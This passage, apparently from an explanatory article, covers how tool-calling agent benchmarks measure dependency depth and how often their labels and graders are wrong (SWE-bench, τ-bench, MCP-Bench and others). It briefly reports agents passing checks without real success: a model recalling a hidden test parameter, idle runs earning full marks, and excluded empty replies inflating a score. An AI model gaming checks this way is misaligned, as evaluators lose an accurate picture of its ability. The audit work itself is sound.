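| A single chain of ten calls | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine separate lookups, then one call that uses them all | 10 | 2 | 362,880 |

The refund has three legal orders because C can come anywhere before D. In the kettle task, the agent can look up the two deliveries in either order. The policy lookup then fits in any of five places before the refund, and the search for a blue kettle fits in any of seven places before the agent places the new order. This gives 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 legal orders.

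### Grading dependencies instead of order

A grader that stores one order for the kettle task would reject the other 69 legal orders. Agents don't choose among legal orders at random, so the share of correct runs the grader rejects depends on which orders they favor. If a grader accepts only A-B-C-D-E, an agent that always reads the policy first will fail every refund, while an equally good agent that reads it just before paying will pass. This can change which model scores higher. A single sequence also can't represent an agent that requests A and C at the same time. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to planning tool use as a sequence, because it hides the flow of data between calls and prevents independent calls from running in parallel.

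A better grader stores the arrows and checks that the agent respected each one. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such a grader in *From Evidence to Action* for SafeActBench, a set of 656 synthetic cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. To test it, they swapped actions that didn't depend on each other in 132 valid runs. The grader accepted all 132, and all 395 runs to which they added an unnecessary lookup.

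One of their examples is a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent has to establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund, and how much it was. The grader fails an agent that pays the right amount without checking, even though the database ends up correct. Looking up a different charge doesn't count as checking, even if the amounts match.

This approach needs someone to decide which facts each task requires. When two annotators independently judged whether 813 requirements were necessary, they agreed on 93.4% (kappa 0.81). That is high agreement, but a task with six or seven requirements is more likely to include a doubtful one than a task with fewer.

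### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs $n$ dependent calls, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the result. Then

$$\text{success} = p^n$$

With $p = 0.95$, this formula gives the earlier figure of 36% for a 20-step chain and about 60% for ten calls.

The formula doesn't include depth. It gives 60% for both the ten-call chain and the nine lookups followed by one call, because all ten calls have to be right in each task. If agents do worse on the chain, $p$ must be lower there. This could easily happen, since an agent in a chain has to work out which call comes next and find the right value in an earlier result.

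The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If the agent notices and fixes 80% of its errors, the effective $p$ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, so the agent completes 82% of twenty-call tasks. How much an agent can repair depends on the tools. A search with a misspelled name usually returns nothing, so the agent can try again. A refund to the wrong customer returns a confirmation, and the shop may not get the money back.

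The formula also fails when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks but gets only 90% of calls right on the other half because it misunderstands one of the tools. Its average accuracy per call is still 95%, but it completes about 56% of twenty-call tasks instead of the 36% given by the formula. In E-Bench's repeated runs, failures were also concentrated mostly in particular tasks.

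Even so, errors do compound in practice. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which agents find and call Alibaba Cloud's tools. A user may ask only for a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, but the agent first has to create a network and a virtual switch. A search based on the user's request can find the load-balancer tool and miss the other two. If the agent must search separately for each missing tool, the chance of finding the whole chain falls exponentially with depth.

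With 3,616 tools available, a single search found all the prerequisites for 24.5% of test queries. Letting the agent keep searching raised this to 56.1%, but the agent never found the full set for long chains. Alibaba's solution works out the chains in advance and returns all the necessary tools after the first search.

### Whether production logs are shallow

Published evidence neither confirms nor refutes the common argument for synthetic tasks that real requests are shallow, because it mostly counts calls or types of request rather than measuring dependency depth. The findings also differ greatly between coding agents and other assistants.

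*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish them. The sessions include 1,996,558 tool calls, about 111 each, which is more than twice the average in *AgentLogs*. Developers wrote more than 229,000 prompts, so the agent made roughly nine calls per prompt.

Coding work can easily produce real dependency chains. An agent might search for an error message, open the file that contains it, edit the file, run the tests, and edit the file again after a failure. Each call after the first depends on the one before it, which makes the task deeper than the refund task. The order of calls in SWE-chat fits this pattern. After a request, agents tend to read and search first, then edit and build, and often finish with version-control commands.

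But much of the work may be wide rather than deep. Agents often read many files before making a change, and those reads may be independent. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent also delegated at least one task to a helper agent, which can create separate branches. Coding sessions are long, averaging 111 calls, but the longest chain of dependent calls in a typical session could be 10 calls long or 60.

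About 16% of the sessions in the sample come from the company that makes the recording tool. The sample may also be missing sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely. If agents fail more often on deep tasks, the missing sessions could include some of the deepest tasks.

Logs from other assistants support the claim slightly better. Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud grouped the requests in one production trace into 224 clusters, and the ten largest accounted for 80.2% of the traffic. If a builder drew 300 tasks at random from that trace, about 241 would come from those ten clusters and about 59 from the other 214. Any deep requests in the rarer clusters would barely appear in the sample.

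Common requests can still be deep, though. Creating a load balancer could be one of the most frequent requests and still need several earlier steps. A builder who wants deep tasks should therefore look in common clusters as well as rare ones.

The most direct support for the view that production logs are shallow comes from a small log at Tencent. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) reports 1,624 tool calls made over 78 days by two developer accounts working on recommendation systems. Of these, 877 (54%) were simple database queries, which the paper says have the shortest chain. Only 76 were for training a model, which comes at the end of a longer chain. However, the paper gives no chain lengths, and two developers' habits are weak evidence about other companies.

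### Inferring dependencies from a log

A log records which calls an agent made and in what order, but normally not why, so researchers have to infer which calls depend on which. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules that compare each call with the next one.

- A data link exists if the next call uses a value from the previous result and the types of the two fields match.
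- A state link exists if the first call changes an object and the next reads or changes the same object.
- A retry link exists if the first call fails and the agent then succeeds with a different tool.

The team applied these rules to more than 200,000 recorded runs. Data links made up 69% of the resulting graph, state links 25% and retry links 6%. Retry links show that agents recover from errors, but they don't necessarily add to a task's depth, because an agent that chose the working tool first wouldn't need the failed call.

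Comparing only neighbouring calls misses some dependencies. Suppose a log contains the refund in the order A-B-C-D-E. The rules can connect A to B and D to E but miss the link from B to D because C comes between them, so the refund would appear to have a depth of two instead of four. Pooling many sessions helps because in a session where the agent read the policy (C) first, B and D would be neighbours and the rules could find the link.

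Pooling doesn't reveal the dependency on the policy itself. The agent reads that the shop refunds late deliveries and decides to pay, but it may not copy anything from the policy into the refund call. In that case, no order of calls would show that D depended on C. Any method that looks for copied values has this problem and misses dependencies that require judgement.

The rules can also produce false links. Many calls contain a setting such as `limit=10`, so a 10 in an earlier result doesn't show that the call depends on that result. Dong and colleagues guard against this by requiring the value to be traceable to the earlier result, and they remove rare links. Links are harder to confirm when, for example, the customer's email address appears in both the original message and the account record, because the log may not show which one the agent used.

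These rules are least suitable for the longest logs. Dong's team excluded general shell commands from the coding sessions it used, but such commands make up more than 45% of the calls in SWE-chat. A single command can search for text, change a file and run a test, so a call isn't a consistent unit.

Alibaba infers dependencies from the tools' descriptions instead of logs, for instance when one tool needs the identifier of an object that another tool creates. This can overestimate depth, because a customer who already has a network and a virtual switch doesn't need to create them again before creating a load balancer.

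A builder can at least calculate an upper limit on dependency depth by counting rounds of calls. Calls issued in the same round can't use each other's results, so the longest chain can't exceed the number of rounds. Fifty calls in six rounds have a depth of at most six. The true depth is often lower, because many agents make independent calls one at a time, but the limit prevents a builder from presenting a large batch of lookups as a deep task.

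### Building chains on purpose

Synthetic tasks let a builder choose a chain of dependent tool calls before writing the request. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses 250 working tools from 28 services that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software. The model o4-mini examines the tools' inputs and outputs for chains, for groups of calls that can run in parallel, and for combinations of the two, then writes a task around what it found.

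The system discards tasks that score below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 out of 10 for usefulness. It rewrites the rest as vaguer requests that don't name the tools, and people inspect the results. One task asks for a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The agent has to find parks, compare driving times, choose three parks, and then check weather, campsites and visitor centres for each. The choice of parks is both a join and a fork, because it combines the results of earlier searches and determines several later ones.

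An LLM judge receives the analysis of the chains along with the agent's run, and rates how well the agent respected dependencies and used parallel calls. GPT-5 had the highest average for dependencies, 0.649 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.339 for parallel calls and efficiency, where no model exceeded 0.36. In contrast, most of the 20 models formatted calls correctly more than 95% of the time. All 20 date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they show how a test of single calls can miss most of the differences between agents.

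The judge's reference could recreate the problem with fixed orders. If o4-mini missed a valid route when it analysed the tools, the judge (also o4-mini by default) might penalise an agent for taking that route. Human inspection reduces this risk.

*MCP-Bench* compares tasks by the number of services they use, so it doesn't establish the effect of dependency depth. A task can use three services with no dependencies between them, or a single service in a long chain of dependent calls. Going from one service to several lowered Llama 3.1 8B's overall score from 0.438 to 0.415 and left GPT-5's almost unchanged, at 0.749 and 0.750.

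ToolSpace sets the number of calls in a task directly. It combines the links from its logs into a graph of tools, starts with a call to one tool, and repeatedly moves to a connected tool. It is more likely to follow more frequent links. The system executes each call before choosing the next, and if a call fails, it undoes that step and tries a different link. Once the sequence has the chosen number of calls and covers enough different environments, a language model writes a request that describes the goal without naming the tools or their order. The system keeps the task only if the recorded calls still work from the original starting state and pass every check.

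Such a walk of 20 calls would have a depth of 20 if every link were necessary. The actual depth could be much lower, because a link shows only that an earlier agent went from one call to the other. The new agent may find the same value elsewhere or skip the call.

Dong and colleagues used the method to make harder versions of AutomationBench, which covers office workflows, and the banking part of τ³-Bench. At least two of three experts approved each of the 398 new tasks.

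| | Average calls, original | Average calls, harder version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT 6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 26.8–43.6 | 56.3–60.6 | 59.2% → 26.3% | 50.8% → 24.7% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 23.1–32.2 | 27.3–36.3 | 51.5% → 35.7% | 46.4% → 29.6% |

The ranges cover the averages of different models. They count the calls agents made, including mistakes and retries, so they don't measure the number of calls the tasks require or their dependency depth. The harder tasks also involve more environments.

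The banking results suggest that extra calls alone don't explain the lower scores. Agents made only about 15% more calls in the harder version. Under the compounding formula, this would lower Opus 5.5's score from 51.5% to about 47%, but the score fell to 35.7%. The rest of the drop could come from deeper chains, moving between environments, or new tasks that are difficult for unrelated reasons.

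### Chains with and without branches

SafeActBench comes closer to separating length from branching. Lin and colleagues distinguish lookups from actions, which are calls that change something. Some cases need one action, some need a linear chain of actions, and others have a branched workflow in which the agent can perform certain actions in any order. For the scores below, each model ran three times per case in its own company's harness.

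| | One action | Linear chain | Branched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per case | 1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Links between actions per case | 0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Required lookups per case | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% |

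Claude, GPT and GLM did better on branched workflows than on linear chains, while DeepSeek and Qwen did worse. Lin and colleagues found the same split when they ran all five models in a common harness. Four of the five models in the table also did at least as well on linear chains as on single actions, whereas the compounding formula predicts worse results on the chains if only the number of actions matters.

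One likely reason is that agents often go wrong before the first action. In single-action runs where the agent acted, it acted before finishing the required lookups 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When it finished the lookups first, it succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations. The difficult dependency is therefore the one between checking and acting, like the arrow from the policy to the refund. Adding a second or third action may matter little if the agent has already gathered the evidence.

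These comparisons don't isolate the effect of branching, because the branched cases have more actions but fewer lookups. The link counts also leave out any chains among the lookups, so a case with one action may still have considerable depth.

### Changing depth while keeping the number of calls fixed

The cleanest test of depth uses the artificial functions that Maekawa's team designed for its generator, FuncBenchGen. The generator creates a chain of the chosen depth, then attaches the remaining required functions without lengthening the longest chain. It can also add irrelevant functions. The agent sees descriptions of all the functions but not the dependency graph, so it has to work out which results fit which inputs.

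Maekawa and colleagues varied the depth of tasks that all required ten calls. They measure depth by counting arrows, so the depths here are one higher than theirs. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks at a depth of two, where nine functions feed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% at depths of five to nine. By the compounding formula, its reliability per call fell from about 99% to below 89%. Because the number of calls never changed, the drop can't be due to longer tasks, as it could be in other benchmarks.

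Changing the depth also changed the number of side branches. A deeper graph of ten calls has fewer, and at a depth of ten it has none. GPT-5 did slightly better at depths of nine and ten than at six to eight, perhaps because it had fewer ways to go wrong. The experiment's settings imply about 50 runs at each depth, so this small improvement could be due to chance, but the fall from 90% to 30% is far too large for that.

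The same experiments can test the compounding formula. GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks implies that $p$ is about 0.94. If $p$ stayed the same on longer tasks, the formula would give GPT-5's success rate on them.

| Required calls | Predicted from five-call tasks | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | n/a | 72.5% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 27.6% | 15.0% |

GPT-5 did much worse than predicted. The longer tasks were also deeper, with an average depth of 3.5 for five calls, 6 for ten and 11 for twenty, so $p$ probably fell as the tasks grew. The change from ten to twenty calls does fit the formula, since the square of 38.2% is 14.6%. This may be a coincidence, because each figure averages easy shallow tasks and difficult deep ones.

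GPT-5's errors show what made the deep tasks difficult. In 79.6% of its faulty calls, it used a value it hadn't obtained yet, and in the rest it used an incorrect one. It never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. Irrelevant functions hurt performance most when their inputs matched the outputs of required functions, because they looked like plausible next steps.

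These errors fell when the researchers had every function return all the values the agent had already found, along with the new result. This gave the agent no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success on five-call tasks with such distractors from 62.5% to 81.3%. Part of the difficulty of deeper tasks therefore comes from keeping track of earlier values, which a better harness can make easier.

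FuncBenchGen probably exaggerates how badly depth affects agents in ordinary use. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number without an error message, whereas real tools often report errors. The functions have meaningless names such as `func_yep` and `func_puf`, but the names of real tools help an agent guess what to do next. The agent can also make at most twice the necessary number of calls. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may cope much better with the same depth.

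A builder can run a similar comparison with realistic tasks. Suppose the refund tool needs both a customer number and an order number. In one version, the customer doesn't know the order number, so the agent has to look up the account before it can find the order. In the other, the message includes the order number, so the agent can fetch the order and the account independently. Both versions need five calls, but the depth falls from four to three and the number of valid call sequences rises from three to six. With many such pairs, each keeping the same shop, policy and correct refund in both versions, the builder could measure the effect of depth without using random function names.

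## Where the labels come from and how often they are wrong

A production log records what the agent did but not what it should have done, so a builder can't determine from the log whether a run was correct, even if they know which calls depend on which.

The user's reaction is only weak evidence of whether the agent acted correctly. If the support agent refunds an order that the policy doesn't cover, the customer says thank you and leaves, and the log looks the same as after a proper refund. If the agent correctly refuses, the customer may complain and ask for a human. Acceptance is stronger evidence when users can check the work, as developers can by running the code, but developers also merge buggy code and abandon good work when their plans change.

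Builders therefore have to get labels from somewhere else. The four common sources prevent different errors.

| Source | Errors it prevents | Errors it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotation | Passing a run that looks successful but breaks a rule | Slips, unstated assumptions, different readings of the same request |
| Running tests | Passing code that looks right but doesn't run | Tests that demand unstated details, tests that miss bugs |
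| Correctness by construction | Wrong arithmetic, invented records, impossible calls | A request that doesn't mean what the generator computed |
| LLM judge | Failing good work because its form is unexpected | Undeserved passes, verdicts that change between runs, mistakes that judges share |

### How far experts agree

To check expert labels, builders have two people label the same runs and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading when most runs are correct. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 refunds. They both call 85 correct and 5 incorrect, and they split on the other 10, with each reviewer approving half of those. They agree on 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the refunds correct, so two people giving out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the reviewers achieve:

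$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If each reviewer had called half the refunds correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The lower kappa reflects a real problem. Of the 15 refunds that at least one reviewer called incorrect, both reviewers called only 5 incorrect.

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experts label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. A step got +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The pairs agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, which is good agreement for a three-way judgement.

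However, the annotators could see the official solutions, as well as labels from three language models. They were given this help because agreement in pilot studies was lower on tasks with complicated environments, such as those from GAIA and τ²-bench, where it was often unclear whether a given step had helped. Neutral steps are especially ambiguous. A search that finds nothing may be a sensible attempt or a waste of time, and sometimes only later steps show which. Language models also had the most trouble labelling these steps.

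A new group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, to test whether those labels had swayed the experts. The group matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 89.1% and conclude that any bias is small. But the 84.06% measures agreement with the final labels, which the original pairs had settled by discussion. On the assumptions used earlier for REAP's annotators, the average original annotator matched the final labels about 94.6% of the time. That makes the gap about 10 points, so the bias could be larger than they conclude. The experts clearly weren't just copying the models, since the final labels matched those of the three models on only 67% to 72% of steps.

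*AgentProcessBench* also has a rule for errors that spread. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent fixes the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the refund agent looks up the wrong customer, then listing that customer's orders and refunding one of them are wrong too. The rule settles many disagreements about labels, but one disputed label near the start of a chain can change all the labels after it.

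### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

A reliable test gives the same result every time, so two graders can't disagree about the result, but the test may still not match the request. SWE-bench, for example, uses tests that developers wrote to check their own bug fixes.

OpenAI tried to remove the bad cases in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding benchmark for new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

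- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks for Python type hints to appear in a diagram, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One developer's change fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
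- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the review, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed them at least some of the time in 64 attempts. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks outside the review may contain more faults. Choosing tasks that a model fails works well for finding tests that are too strict, but poorly for finding ones that are too lenient.

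Other researchers wrote additional tests to find existing ones that were too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly passed. Correcting the results changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard, and the top two agents, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%), and the top agent fell to fifth place.

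New tests can bring back the original problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team found its own tests were tied to details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. The team revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation. Some of the 2,184 rejections may still be mistakes, so the 19.8% is an approximate error rate.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Agents investigated, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

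Models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so fewer than 30% of its tasks are impossible to pass. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete work. A model can also guess or recall what a strict test requires. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't specify, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. A faulty label can therefore reward a model for having already seen the answer.

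### Labels that a solver can check

A program that generates the answer along with the task can avoid many of these faults. In Maekawa's artificial functions, the label is correct because the generator computed it. This is harder when the right answer depends on a written policy, since someone has to translate the policy into rules a program can apply. If a language model does the translation and gets a rule wrong, the label will be wrong every time that rule applies.

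*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the policy into two different forms and a logic solver to find where they conflict.

1. The system picks related passages from a manual, and the model writes a scenario about them.
2. The model writes checks on the agent's calls: which ones it must make, which it must not make, and in what order.
3. Separately, the model describes the same passages as a "world model", which lists what must be true before each tool can run and what changes afterward.
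4. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree.

In the refund task, suppose the checks require a refund and an email but not the policy lookup, while the world model allows a refund only after the agent has read the policy. The solver would find A-B-D-E, which passes the checks but violates the world model's rule. A language model then decides which of the two is wrong and repairs it. The solver also looks for checks that are too strict. If one check required the agent to list the orders before fetching the policy, the solver would find C-A-B-D-E, which the world model allows and only that check rejects.

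The system generated 703 cases in six domains, and 297 passed in both directions after up to five rounds of repair. The team inspected these by hand and removed 12, mostly for problems such as requiring an exact string, which left 285. A fault rate of 4% after automatic checking is low compared with the rates found in audits of SWE-bench, but the team was inspecting its own work.

Agreement between the two translations doesn't prove that either is right. GPT-5.4 wrote both, so it could misread a sentence the same way twice, and the solver would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues looked for such cases and found none. The solver also can't detect conflicts that need more than 16 calls, so this method is weakest on the longest tasks. And since about 60% of the generated cases dropped out, the benchmark probably favors rules that are easy to state formally.

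### Judges with and without the answer

An LLM judge can grade work that no program can check. To see how well judges handle chains of tool calls, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, built 3,808 synthetic tasks with six shapes of dependency graph:

- linear, where each call feeds the next
- fan-out, where one call feeds several
- fan-in, where several calls feed one, as the orders and the policy feed the refund
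- diamond, where the chain splits and rejoins
- optional enrichment, where extra lookups add to a main path
- loop-like, where the agent repeats a group of calls

Five models attempted the tasks at three levels of difficulty. A program compared their calls with the reference and gave marks from 0 to 1 for the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and the coverage of the request. Six LLM judges then marked the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference calls and once without. If the program's mark is $p$ and the judge's is $\ell$, their alignment is

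$$1 - |p - \ell|$$

averaged over all the marks. Fan-out tasks were easiest to judge, and fan-in and loop-like tasks were hardest.

The paper reports that on hard tasks without the reference, all six judges, regardless of size, reached an alignment of 77% to 82%. Alignment depended much more on which agent they were marking. It was 69% to 73% for the weakest agent, SmolLM3-3B, and 83% to 85% for Llama-3.3-70B. Averaged over the five agents, the best and worst judges were less than two points apart, so paying for a stronger judge would have brought almost no gain.

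Even 80% alignment is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the agents' average mark $p$, since $1 - |p - 1| = p$. When judging without a reference, the judges were told to start from full marks. Starting from 0.5 instead raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, and by at most one point for the others.

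Agreement between judges shows the same problem. Pairs of judges gave the same mark 92.6% of the time without the reference and 79.1% of the time with it. But kappa was only 0.56 without the reference (0.42 with it), because judges who mostly give full marks often agree by chance. A panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge, so the judges must often make the same mistakes.

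Giving judges the reference answer lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the drop was in the marks for order. In a test on one agent's work, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard tasks was the same whether the reference was the right one or came from a different task. Seeing a reference apparently changed how Gemini marked, but the reference's contents hardly mattered.

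The program's marks aren't perfect either. Its order score is the fraction of calls in the same position as in the reference. If the reference is A-B-C-D-E, a correct refund in the order C-A-B-D-E matches only in the last two positions and scores 0.4. A judge loses 0.6 in alignment for rightly giving it full marks. One person checked the program's marks on 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the marks overall, but with only 82.5% of those for arguments, where the program had penalised harmless extras.

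The difficulty levels are also labels. A language model made each task harder by making the request vaguer while keeping the same reference calls. Verma and colleagues' validation confirmed that the hard version was harder than the medium one for 93.9% of tasks, but the verdict that medium was harder than easy was unanimous for only 58.1%. Many of the other medium requests were closer to paraphrases of the easy ones. The drop in judges' accuracy from medium to hard is therefore better evidence about difficulty than the drop from easy to medium.

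### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked how often the official verdicts of four widely used benchmarks were wrong. Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, test agents on large collections of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol. Three experts read the full record of each run and settled their disagreements, which took about 11 minutes of labour per task.

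| Benchmark | Grader | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Final state and required statements | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Parsed calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

These rates are for Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the others. A wrong label has no visible effect until an agent's run exposes it, so another agent could have a higher or lower rate on the same tasks.

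Many of the errors on BFCL came from the grader comparing too much, which made it fail some runs over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request. It also ended some runs before the agent could correct itself. The LLM judges gave credit for work the agent hadn't done, or checked only the final answer.

Eight of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench marked a good run as a failure. In one, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent makes all the right changes and answers $708 ($402 plus $306). The label is $1,628, which includes flights the customer has just cancelled. The other three wrong verdicts marked a bad run as a pass. A customer asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without returning anything. The expected final state is the same as the starting state, so the agent passes.

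A builder can easily find this last kind of fault by submitting a run in which the agent does nothing. *Veritas* (2026) tried this on τ²-bench and found 23 tasks where doing nothing earned full marks. On 33 others, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one run that was slightly wrong by design.

LiveMCPBench was also inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times, and its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Repeated runs should vary less than that, since some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, but the judge also wrote a new rubric for each task every time, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

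The team repaired labels and graders, but the paper gives no new scores for the repaired benchmarks. For τ²-bench, we can estimate from the counts that reversing eight undeserved failures and three undeserved passes would add a net five successes in 112 runs, or 4.5 percentage points.

Other studies did measure scores after corrections. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated τ-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use, so a correct agent could match the label only by luck. After repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on six faulty airline tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. Translation can't explain the gain, because the model's score on the other airline tasks fell from 95.1% to 85.4%. Some weaker models did worse on the six repaired tasks,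 but those results are noisy because each task was run only three times.

Yano and colleagues also found a scoring fault with a much larger effect. τ-bench excluded runs that kept ending in an empty reply or a malformed call, treating them as infrastructure failures. Half of the airline runs by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended in empty replies. Its official score was 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. With those runs counted as failures, it scored 28.7%.

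Corrections can raise or lower scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 agents that turn questions into database queries. Scores rose for twelve agents and fell for four, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The largest gain took one agent from 62% to 81%. The rankings also shifted considerably.

Careful work by hand doesn't prevent these faults. According to Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys included cancellations that the written policy forbids. Princeton's 48% is far higher than the 10% in *J-tau*, partly because later versions of τ-bench had already fixed some tasks.

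A much larger survey suggests that such rates are normal. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those involving agents or tools. Reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate holds for agent tasks, about 15% of them have a major fault, not counting any the model missed. With an earlier model, the same system found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. Language models are still useful for finding faults that benchmark authors overlook. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used them to find 12 faults in a 102-task science benchmark, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12.

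### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose the labels reject a share $e$ of correct runs and accept a share $f$ of incorrect ones. An agent that really succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks will score

$$s = p(1-e) + (1-p)f$$

With $e = 0.10$ and $f = 0$, a perfect agent scores 90%. Agents that really succeed 95% and 90% of the time score 85.5% and 81%. This 90% cap matters most for strong agents, because near it most of their remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark, and further progress doesn't show in their scores.

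If the errors affect all agents equally, they shrink the gap between two agents to $1 - e - f$ of its true size but can't reverse it. With both error rates at 18.5%, a real lead of 5 points becomes about 3. A reversal requires errors that hurt one agent more than the other, as in this invented example with 200 tasks, 20 of them mislabeled.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 180 tasks with sound labels | 144 | 139 |
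| Correct on the 20 faulty tasks, but failed | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong on the faulty tasks in the same way as the label, so passed | 0 | 8 |
| Real success rate | 80% | 75.5% |
| Benchmark score | 72% | 73.5% |

B ranks first, despite being worse, because it makes the same mistakes as the answer key. This is a real risk when B, or a model trained on similar data, wrote the key, or when B has seen the public answers. A few tasks with these shared mistakes can change the order of closely matched agents. Even without considering label errors, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) couldn't reliably order any of the 29 pairs it compared at the top of SWE-bench Verified.

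Strict graders can also hurt some agents more than others. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the final state with a program and uses an LLM judge only for matters such as the quality of a reply. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, and the other 19 were all good runs that it marked as failures. None of those 19 runs were by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 66 of 70 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts. GPT-4o-mini passed 58 according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts, so the benchmark showed a gap of eight tasks between the two models when the real gap was two.

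Long tasks are more exposed to label errors if every step needs its own label. If each step label has a probability $q$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a task with $n$ labelled steps contains at least one wrong label is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Labelled steps | Tasks with a wrong label, if 2% of step labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
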